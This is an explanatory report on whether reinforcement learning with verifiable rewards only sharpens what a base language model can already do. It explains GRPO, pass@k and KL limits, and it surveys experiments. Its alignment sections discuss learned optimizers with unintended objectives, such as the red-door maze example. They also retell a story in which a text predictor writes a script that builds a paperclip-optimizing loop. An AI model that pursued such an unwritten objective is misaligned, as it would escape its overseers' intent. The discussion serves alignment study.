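# What follows for AI alignment if reinforcement learning only sharpens a language model

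## Background: predictors, verifiers and loops

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of writing. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. The reasoning models that OpenAI, DeepSeek and other companies have released since 2024 go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

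A model does much better on a single try after RLVR than before it, but researchers disagree about why. One explanation, called sharpening, is that the training moves probability towards good answers the base model could already produce. The stronger, sharpening-only claim is that RLVR does nothing else for capability.

The dispute matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A long-standing worry in the field is that a harmless text predictor could start pursuing goals if someone runs it in a loop of attempts and checks and then trains it on the results. RLVR trains models in roughly this way.

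### A distribution over answers

Given a prompt, a base model defines a probability for every possible response. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability of response y given prompt x as π(y | x). One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives probabilities for the next token only. A sampling program draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make a response with probability 0.36.

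Because the sampler draws at random, a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. It is therefore more useful to ask how often the model solves a problem than whether it can. In this report, p is the share of single attempts at a problem that end in a correct answer.

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they commit to an answer, so a single attempt can be long. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response in their mathematics tests. Each forward pass can draw on all the text so far, so a longer chain of thought gives the model more computation for the problem, and the model may correct an early error in a later line.

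### One step of RLVR

A verifier is the check that supplies the reward. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known result. In programming, it runs the code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. It returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

A training step starts with one problem and a group of responses, all sampled from the current model. The verifier marks each. The training program then works out how much better or worse each response did than its group, a quantity called the advantage. In the widely used method GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the formula is

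advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose the group has eight responses and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The program then adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens of the first kind more probable and those of the second kind less. Had only one response of the eight been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65: a rare success gets a harder push.

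Two methods usually limit how much reinforcement learning changes the model. Clipping limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by shifting a token's probability. The other method is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself.

Every token in a response receives the same advantage, as the formulation in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) makes explicit, so a mistake that the chain of thought later corrects is reinforced as much as the correction. The verifier checks only the outcome, so RLVR of this kind does not directly score the intermediate reasoning (*Know What You Know*, 2026). When all the responses in a group are correct, or none are, every advantage is zero and, apart from the drift penalty, the model learns nothing from the problem, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains. For a problem with p = 0.02,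 a group of eight contains no correct response about 85% of the time, and a group of 64 contains none about 27% of the time.

The training maximizes expected reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over the training problems. The objective has no term for the range of problems the model can solve, though training might widen that range as a by-product.

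### One attempt and many

To tell a model that cannot solve a problem from one that seldom does, researchers let it try more than once. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one problem with success rate p, and independent attempts, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (p = 0.02), the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of p. Three of them, 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, come from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). They are the success rates of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on three real programming problems chosen to illustrate the spread in difficulty.

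| Success rate of one attempt (p) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |

Codex solved 28.8% of the full set of 164 hand-written problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had the same 28.8% success rate per sample, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. Almost a third stayed unsolved, so success rates must vary widely between problems, with some close to zero. One therefore has to apply the formula to each problem and then average the results, rather than apply it to the benchmark's average score.

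Even for a single problem, p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead drew n samples per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that k samples chosen at random from the n would include at least one correct sample. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

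A model's reach is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of samples and tokens. Yue and colleagues' main finding is that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions once k, the number of samples per problem, is large. They also point out that with an astronomical k, even random tokens would hit on a correct solution, so without a stated limit every problem would be within reach.

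### Finding an answer and checking one

Some problems have a generator-verifier gap, meaning that it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. One example is finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. With pencil and paper, the obvious method is to try the primes in order, and 23 of them fail before 89 succeeds. But anyone told that the answer is 89 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Sudoku has the same gap, and so does much of programming, where running the tests may take seconds and writing the code may take a week.

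Huang and colleagues connect the gap to computational complexity theory, which gives reasons to expect that checking an answer often takes less computation than finding one. For example, the probability a language model assigns to a given response can be computed by multiplying its token probabilities, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

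The gap makes many attempts useful, since ninety-nine wrong answers do little harm if something reliably picks out the one correct answer. The Codex experiments show how much the method of picking matters. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem. With a hundred samples per problem and unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Choosing by the model's own confidence therefore achieved about a sixth of the gain from choosing by unit tests.

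Plenty of work has no such test. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of economic policy and transit system design, neither of which can be checked with a unit test.

### Amplification and distillation

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the field the terms "amplification" and "distillation" for the two steps of running a model in a loop and then training it on the results. Amplification means getting better answers from a model by using more computation around it. Distillation means training the model to give those answers directly.

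His 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* illustrates this with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Given a board position, the program's network outputs a first guess at good moves and an estimate of who will win. In the amplification step, the program uses the network to guide 1,600 steps of tree search, which explores possible continuations, and chooses its move from the search results rather than the first guess. In the distillation step, training adjusts the network to predict the search's choice without running the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target, and the cycle repeats.

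Christiano hoped to use the cycle for tasks without a score. In the 2018 paper, a human expert splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the model and combines their answers. The model then trains on the combined answer. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding distances in a graph, with a hand-coded program in place of the human expert. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. Christiano and colleagues conceded that such tasks do not show whether people can break up messy real questions in the same way.

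RLVR fits the pattern with the simplest possible amplifier, which samples a group of answers, checks them with the verifier, and trains the model towards those that passed. Christiano and colleagues distinguished AlphaGo Zero, which has an external objective, from their own scheme, in which the objective lies only in how the human directs the copies. RLVR is like AlphaGo Zero in this respect, because the verifier decides what counts as correct just as the rules of Go decide who won. Christiano argued that the difference matters for safety, because letting a well-meaning model "think longer" might keep it well-meaning, whereas tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would not.

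### Learned optimizers

In both cases the training process searches for network weights that score well. Whether the trained network also searches is a separate question. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a vocabulary for discussing it. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal algorithm, not on how effective its behaviour looks. A planning program is an optimizer by this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because the search that made it good at this took place in its designer's head.

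A learned optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that meets this definition. Its internal objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek either doors or red things. Its training record would look the same in both cases, and only a maze with blue doors would show which it had learned.

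Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might produce a searcher. Training has P bits of optimization to divide among N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It can put all the bits into ready-made responses, which gives each situation P/N, or it can use f(x) bits to build a searcher that contributes x bits of its own in every situation. With the searcher, each situation gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that P is 1,000 and a searcher that contributes 10 bits takes 400 to build. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits from ready-made responses alone or 70 with the searcher. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits from ready-made responses alone or 16 with the searcher. The model therefore suggests that variety favours search, though Hubinger and colleagues call several of its assumptions questionable.

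### From predictor to optimizer in three steps

The worry begins with a model that only predicts text. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines such a model with no wants, no memory between runs and no plans that last beyond a single forward pass. It was trained to match text and has no preferences about what happens after it produces its output.

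However, a loop that keeps what scores well is optimizing, regardless of what is inside it. In the essay, someone asks the model for a better way to get paperclips, and it outputs a short script. The script would query the model for ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code. If someone ran the script, a system that optimizes for paperclips could form around the model without the model becoming any smarter. The story is not evidence, and it ends in catastrophe only if several unlikely things happen. But this kind of loop is common in software engineering. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes coding agents, which are language models that run tools in a loop, as brute-force tools for finding solutions. He says they can often reach a clear goal through repeated attempts if they have a way to test their progress.

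Finally, training on the loop's output puts the optimization into the model. In the essay, the optimizer stays outside the network. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, trained its network to produce as a first guess what had previously taken 1,600 steps of search, and RLVR does something similar with a verifier's verdicts. If the network learns a procedure for searching and scoring, it becomes a learned optimizer with an objective that nobody wrote down. Training on the loop's output doesn't necessarily teach it such a procedure, and Christiano and colleagues expected that a distilled model would generally not copy the structure of the process it learned from.

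The sharpening-only claim concerns this last step. Take the problem with p = 0.02 again, and suppose that after RLVR the model solves it 87% of the time in one attempt. Before training, reaching that success rate took a hundred attempts and a verifier. If the claim is right, training only did the search in advance, and a user could have got the same answers by sampling the base model enough times and checking the results. Testers could then find dangerous abilities in the base model by sampling it long enough. If the claim is wrong, training on the loop's output can teach a model to produce answers that would not appear in any practical number of base-model samples, and testing the base model would miss them. Either way, we would still need to explain how the trained model solves the problem in one attempt. It may go straight to a good approach, or it may try, judge and discard options within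 its chain of thought. Only the second process begins to resemble the optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues defined.

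## What it means to say that training only sharpens a model

The sharpening-only claim can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them when arguing about it. It can mean that RLVR never enables a model to produce an answer that the base model had no chance of producing. It can mean that the trained model solves no problem that the base model can't solve with the same number of samples. Or it can mean that the model learned a procedure for working through problems in pretraining, and that RLVR only selects among the ways this procedure can run, without changing it.

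Researchers can settle the claim about impossible answers with a little mathematics, and they can test the claim about reach by sampling both models many times. The claim about the procedure is harder to test because it concerns what happens inside the network. It is also the claim most directly relevant to the worry about learned optimizers.

### Impossible answers

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Powers of e are always positive, so every token gets a probability above zero. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that this holds for every finite response the generation rules permit. RLVR can therefore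 only change the probabilities of responses that the base model could already produce.

By that standard, pretraining would count as sharpening too, because even an untrained network gives a correct proof a nonzero probability. If the network gives each of 100,000 tokens an equal chance, a particular 100-token proof has a probability of 10^−500.

Sampling software can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. Yue and colleagues used a common setting, top-p 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to make up 95% of the probability, and drops the rest. A response that requires a dropped token will never appear, no matter how many times one samples. But users can change this setting, so these zeros aren't evidence of what the model has learned.

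### How a reward shifts the probabilities

It is more useful to ask how much probability training can move, which depends on the penalty for drifting away from the base model. For a single prompt, write π₀(y) for the base model's probability of response y, π(y) for the trained model's, and r(y) for the reward. Training looks for the π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they come apart. The number β sets the price of drift. Huang and colleagues give the exact solution, which is

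π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

We can see why by taking logarithms and rearranging, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

With a verifier that returns 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/β) and that of every wrong one by 1, before Z rescales them all. If the base model's success rate is p, and w stands for exp(1/β), the trained model's success rate is

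wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Training multiplies the odds of success by w. Suppose w is 1,000, which corresponds to a β of about 0.145. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, training raises its success rate to about 91%. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, training raises the rate only to about 0.1%, and a rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

This limit depends on measuring drift from a fixed reference. Some schemes for long training runs, such as ProRL, periodically replace the reference with the current model. The penalty then restarts from zero, and the odds can grow by another factor of w. The table shows what three such rounds would do in the ideal case.

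| Base model's success rate | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Other developers drop the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did when they compared six training algorithms. A model that perfectly maximized reward alone would solve every training problem it had any chance of solving before training. In practice, the number of sampled responses limits what the model can learn. If it solves a problem once per million attempts, a run that samples responses in groups of eight would need about 125,000 groups on that problem to expect one correct response.

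The formula also implies that ideal sharpening never lowers a success rate, since w is greater than 1. An ideally sharpened model would therefore match or beat its base model at pass@k for every k. It would also preserve the proportions among correct responses, so a rare correct method would make up the same share of them as before. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model, training has done something other than ideal sharpening.

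Habits that carry over between problems could have this effect. Suppose a base model tries method A in 90% of its attempts and method B in 10%, and method A works on most of the training problems. Training might raise method A's share to 99.9% on all problems. On a new problem that only method B solves, the base model would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred attempts, but the trained model would have only about a 10% chance of doing so.

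### Sharpening without a verifier

Huang and colleagues define sharpening formally, without an outside verifier. Each response gets a self-reward, a score computed from the base model alone. A sharpened model returns, for each prompt, roughly the response with the highest self-reward. Their main example of a self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response, so the ideal sharpened model would always give the base model's most probable response.

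Huang and colleagues wanted to explain how a model can improve by training on its own output. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that such training can't create information the model lacked. They argue that the model already has the information, but extracting it takes a lot of computation. Finding the most probable response requires a search, and training can store the results of that search in the weights. In their experiments, they sampled 50 responses per question and kept the one with the highest self-reward. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. Training models on responses chosen this way also improved them.

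If we put this self-reward into the formula for the optimum, exp(log π₀(y)/β) becomes π₀(y)^(1/β), so π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β). This is the base model's distribution raised to a power and rescaled, regardless of which answers are right. For example, if a base model gives one wrong answer probability 0.6, the right answer 0.3 and another wrong answer 0.1, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives the first wrong answer 94% and the right answer 6%. A verifier with w = 1,000 would give the right answer 99.8%. Self-sharpening therefore helps only where the model's most probable answers tend to be right. A verifier adds information about which answers are right, so RLVR can promote a response that the base model ranked low.

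If RLVR achieved no more than self-sharpening, a user could get the same results from the base model without any training. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du proposed a method for this, power sampling, in 2025, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it. The sampler aims to draw whole responses from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power. It repeatedly redraws part of a response, then keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable it is. By contrast, lowering the sampling temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, sharpens each token choice separately, without accounting for what could follow it.

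Karan and Du reported that power sampling came close to GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect. On three base models, power sampling gained 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling, or 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR. It also did not widen the range of problems solved. In eight runs with Qwen3-4B, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408.

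Zhang and colleagues also tested power sampling on harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. It gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. They tested only one configuration, with a cap of 8,192 tokens, so a better sampler might recover more. Still, their results suggest that RLVR does more than concentrate probability on the responses that were already most probable under the base model.

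### Comparing reach

Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR enables a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on harder competition problems. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The base models' prompts contained no worked examples, which should, if anything, have put those models at a disadvantage.

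On every benchmark, the base models overtook the trained ones as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME scores. On AIME 2024, these models started up to nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but lost that lead as k rose. Tests on programming and on mathematics with diagrams showed the same pattern, though the starting models there were not strictly base models, because they had already been trained further after pretraining.

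A more direct comparison is to list which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. In one stretch of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. So even in these results, the problems solved after training were only approximately a subset of those solved before it.

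The base model also did not always overtake the trained models at large k. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms under matched conditions. On MATH-500, which was not part of the training, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. Three of the six also scored slightly higher than the base model on held-out problems from the same source as the training problems. Longer training removed the advantage. After 450 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on the held-out problems had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, but pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%.

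Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It stayed clearly above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. Pass@k can therefore detect new abilities when a training method produces them, which makes it less likely that a low curve only reflects a limit of the test.

### Lucky answers

A correct answer does not prove correct reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that writes careless solutions still has many chances to reach the right answer by luck.

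To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the working on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and it gave at least one response with correct reasoning throughout for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could guess without any working. Among the remaining hard problems whose working they could judge clearly, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but the trained model had no advantage in them.

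In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion by checking reasoning on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the share of problems for which at least one of K responses has both the right answer and a correct chain of thought. There were too many responses for people to read, so the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge each one several times and checked some of its judgments by hand.

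Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained from it by RLVR. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up as K grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. The 2025 result deserves more weight, because the base model's training data predates that competition and can't contain its solutions. The difference was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva. They suggest that this is because the training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

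Wen and colleagues also offer a reason why checking only answers should improve reasoning. They assume that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of the chains of thought are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Under the GRPO formula, a sound chain gets an average advantage of about +1.46 and a flawed one about −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. But a flawed chain that reaches the right answer still gets a positive advantage. They found that even late in training, many correct answers to easy training problems came from flawed reasoning.

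If the automatic judge is reliable, the AIME results are evidence against the claim about reach, because the trained model must have found sound solutions to at least some problems that the base model never soundly solved in 1,024 attempts. But Wen and colleagues counted reasoning as correct only if it was accurate and complete, so the judge might favour a model that writes out its working more fully, even where another model had the same idea.

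### Lost variety

A trained model might also do worse than its base model at large k, such as 256 attempts, because its attempts resemble each other, even if it is the more capable model. Zhang and colleagues measured this repetition in Qwen3-4B. In 16 responses to the same AIME problem, the base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, and the trained model wrote only 3.2.

Yue and colleagues tried to correct for this by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so they concluded that reduced randomness explains only part of the narrowing.

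This correction may not be enough, because the randomness of individual tokens and the variety of final answers can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues measured both with entropy, which is higher when probability is more evenly spread. In the ProRL model, the average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers over 32 responses fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Raising the temperature makes the tokens more varied, but it may not bring back the approaches the model abandoned.

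If a trained model does poorly because its attempts have become less varied, the poor result still matters for judging what a user will get from it. But the result doesn't show that training taught the model nothing new, because a narrow range of attempts can hide what it learned.

### Perplexity

Yue and colleagues added a test that doesn't depend on drawing a correct answer. They took responses from the trained model and measured how well the base model predicted them, using perplexity:

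perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a coin toss. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and had both models answer each problem 16 times. The base model predicted the trained model's responses about as well as it predicted the most predictable of its own. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model's distribution.

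The inference rests on a small sample of two problems. It also relies on perplexity, which is an average, so a long stretch of predictable text can hide a few choices that the base model would almost never make. If the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9 each and the ten decisive tokens a probability of 0.001 each, the solution's perplexity is about 1.19. That is lower than the 1.25 of a solution whose tokens all have probability 0.8, yet the base model would make all ten decisive choices only once in 10^30 attempts. A trained model that spends more words restating the question would also lower its perplexity, even if its reasoning were no more likely under the base model.

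The test shows that RLVR had not made the model's output very unlike the text its base model produces. But only sampling from the base model can show whether it would reach the same solution within a thousand attempts.

### Problems gained and lost

An average score can also hide the fact that the trained model solves some new problems but fails others that the starting model solved. Wu and colleagues therefore checked whether each problem was solved by both models, only the starting model, only the trained model, or neither. They used up to 8,192 samples per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 in some puzzle tasks.

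One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 2,388 of the problems that its starting model had solved, lost 175 and gained 48 that the starting model had not solved. Five other trained models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, also lost more problems than they gained, though some differences were small. One of the 14-billion-parameter models, for example, gained 8 and lost 23. The six trained models kept 93% to 99% of the problems that their starting models had solved, and at most 2% of the problems they solved were new.

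The effect of training varied between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, the starting model solved 12% of the problems in one attempt and ProRL solved 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. This is what one would expect from successful sharpening. On a task about counting animals' legs, the starting model solved 4% in one attempt and ProRL solved 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL solved 30%. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

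Random sampling makes these counts noisy. If a model solves a problem once in n attempts on average, a run of n attempts will contain a success about 63% of the time, so two runs of the same model would give different results on many such problems. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain 48 against 175. Zero successes in 8,192 attempts are also consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.04%, at the 95% confidence level.

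The ProRL comparison also started with a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, not with a base model. Some of the abilities that the model kept or lost may therefore have come from another model's reinforcement learning. The comparison shows what additional RLVR did to a model that could already reason at length, but it can't show how much of that reasoning came from pretraining.

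In another experiment, Wu and colleagues did start with a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on the same set of problems in two ways, by imitation of worked solutions and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of the problems with one attempt, and the imitation-trained model solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model solved 67%, the base model 63% and the DAPO model 55%. Imitation maintained or increased the total number of problems solved on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Improving pass@1 therefore does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and neither does reinforcement learning.

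All these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models, or the same models with much more training, could behave differently.

### Whether training rewrites the procedure

Even if the base model, given unlimited samples, eventually solved every problem the trained model could, training might still have changed how the model reasons. Some readers of Yue and colleagues' paper have defended the stronger conclusion that training leaves the model's way of reasoning unchanged, by distinguishing a network from the algorithm it has learned.

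A network trained to work as a calculator that ends in a softmax has some tiny probability of answering "2 + 2 =" with "duck". But no step of the arithmetic it learned leads to "duck". If a sampler draws that word, it is noise rather than the result of an unusual calculation.

By this argument, a language model is in the same position. In a few hundred samples, even the unlikely outputs come from genuine runs of its learned algorithm. A googol of samples (10^100) would also include correct proofs produced by chance, as would that many samples from a random network. RLVR can pick the best of the genuine runs, but if the learned algorithm can't express a skill, RLVR would be no more likely to find it than if it had started from random weights.

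The reply is that each RLVR update changes the weights that produce the next responses, so training does not choose just once from a fixed set of runs. Rewarded habits become more common, which lets the model combine them in ways that were previously too rare to matter, and the verifier can then reward those combinations. Over many rounds, the model could move from what its original algorithm was likely to do towards what the network was capable of producing. Crossing pass@k curves can't rule this out, since they would also appear if the base model simply sampled more widely.

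Training can sharpen a model in one sense of the word but not in another, as a task of twenty steps shows. If the base model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the trained model completes the task 82% of the time. Anyone who drew a thousand samples from each model would conclude that training had extended what the model can do. Yet training might only have made familiar steps more reliable, without adding a new algorithm.

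We can find out which it is only by looking at what changed in the model. Zhang and colleagues compared the most likely next tokens of Qwen3-4B-Base and its RLVR-trained version at every position on 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's token where the two differed and sampled from the base model everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone. That is about 90% of the gain from RLVR, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%.

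Borrowing four per cent of the tokens is a bigger change than it sounds. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own, so an average response contained roughly 250 borrowed choices. Each one affected everything that the base model wrote afterwards.

Part of the gain came from the trained model's usual first word, "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with it raised pass@1 to 13.2%. When Zhang and colleagues kept this opening and used the base model's most likely token at each point of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. Choosing the base model's most likely tokens more consistently was therefore not enough, and most of the further gain depended on choosing different tokens at those points.

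Copying the trained model's habit of writing "Wait" before checking a step did not work either. A rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places in the base model's text cut pass@1 to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLVR may improve the model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong.

With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the base model 61.6%, though the difference between the hybrid and the base model could be due to chance. This supports the suspicion that a trained model's narrow range of attempts can conceal the value of what it learned. The experiment shows where the base and trained models made different choices, but not whether the trained model made them using mechanisms the base model already had or new ones.

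In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) directly examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 checkpoints of GRPO training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable kinds of text. They trained one autoencoder on data from all the checkpoints so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

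Only about ten features changed substantially. The changes were gradual and were larger near the model's output than in its earlier layers. The features that strengthened corresponded to arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and the beginnings of new steps. Some of those that weakened corresponded to the objects and units in the problems.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the starting model's activity without training it. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RLVR-trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less with either method. Du and colleagues report that the features recover around 80% of RLVR's gain, but this gain came largely from putting answers where the grading program could find them.

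Training for 2,000 more steps had a different effect, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also identified a set of features involved in arithmetic reasoning. Removing these features substantially reduced accuracy, but adding them to the starting model recovered only a small part of the gain. They take this as a sign that reasoning depends on a computation the model sustains as it works, and that adding a fixed signal can't install it.

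A separate test used 29 GSM8K problems that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong with greedy decoding and the RLVR-trained model got right. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. This result fits the sharpening-only claim, but the problems were not very hard for the base model, which solved 23.5% of them with a single random sample and 78% with eight. The difficult cases for the claim are problems that a base model fails after thousands of attempts.

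Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested whether a model's representation of mistakes changes during RLVR. They took 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and planted arithmetic errors in the model's correct solutions. At each checkpoint they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the corrupted working from the original using the model's internal activity. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one type of error, scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, and they were similarly flat for two other types. Another probe, trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but little better than chance on the reasoning steps.

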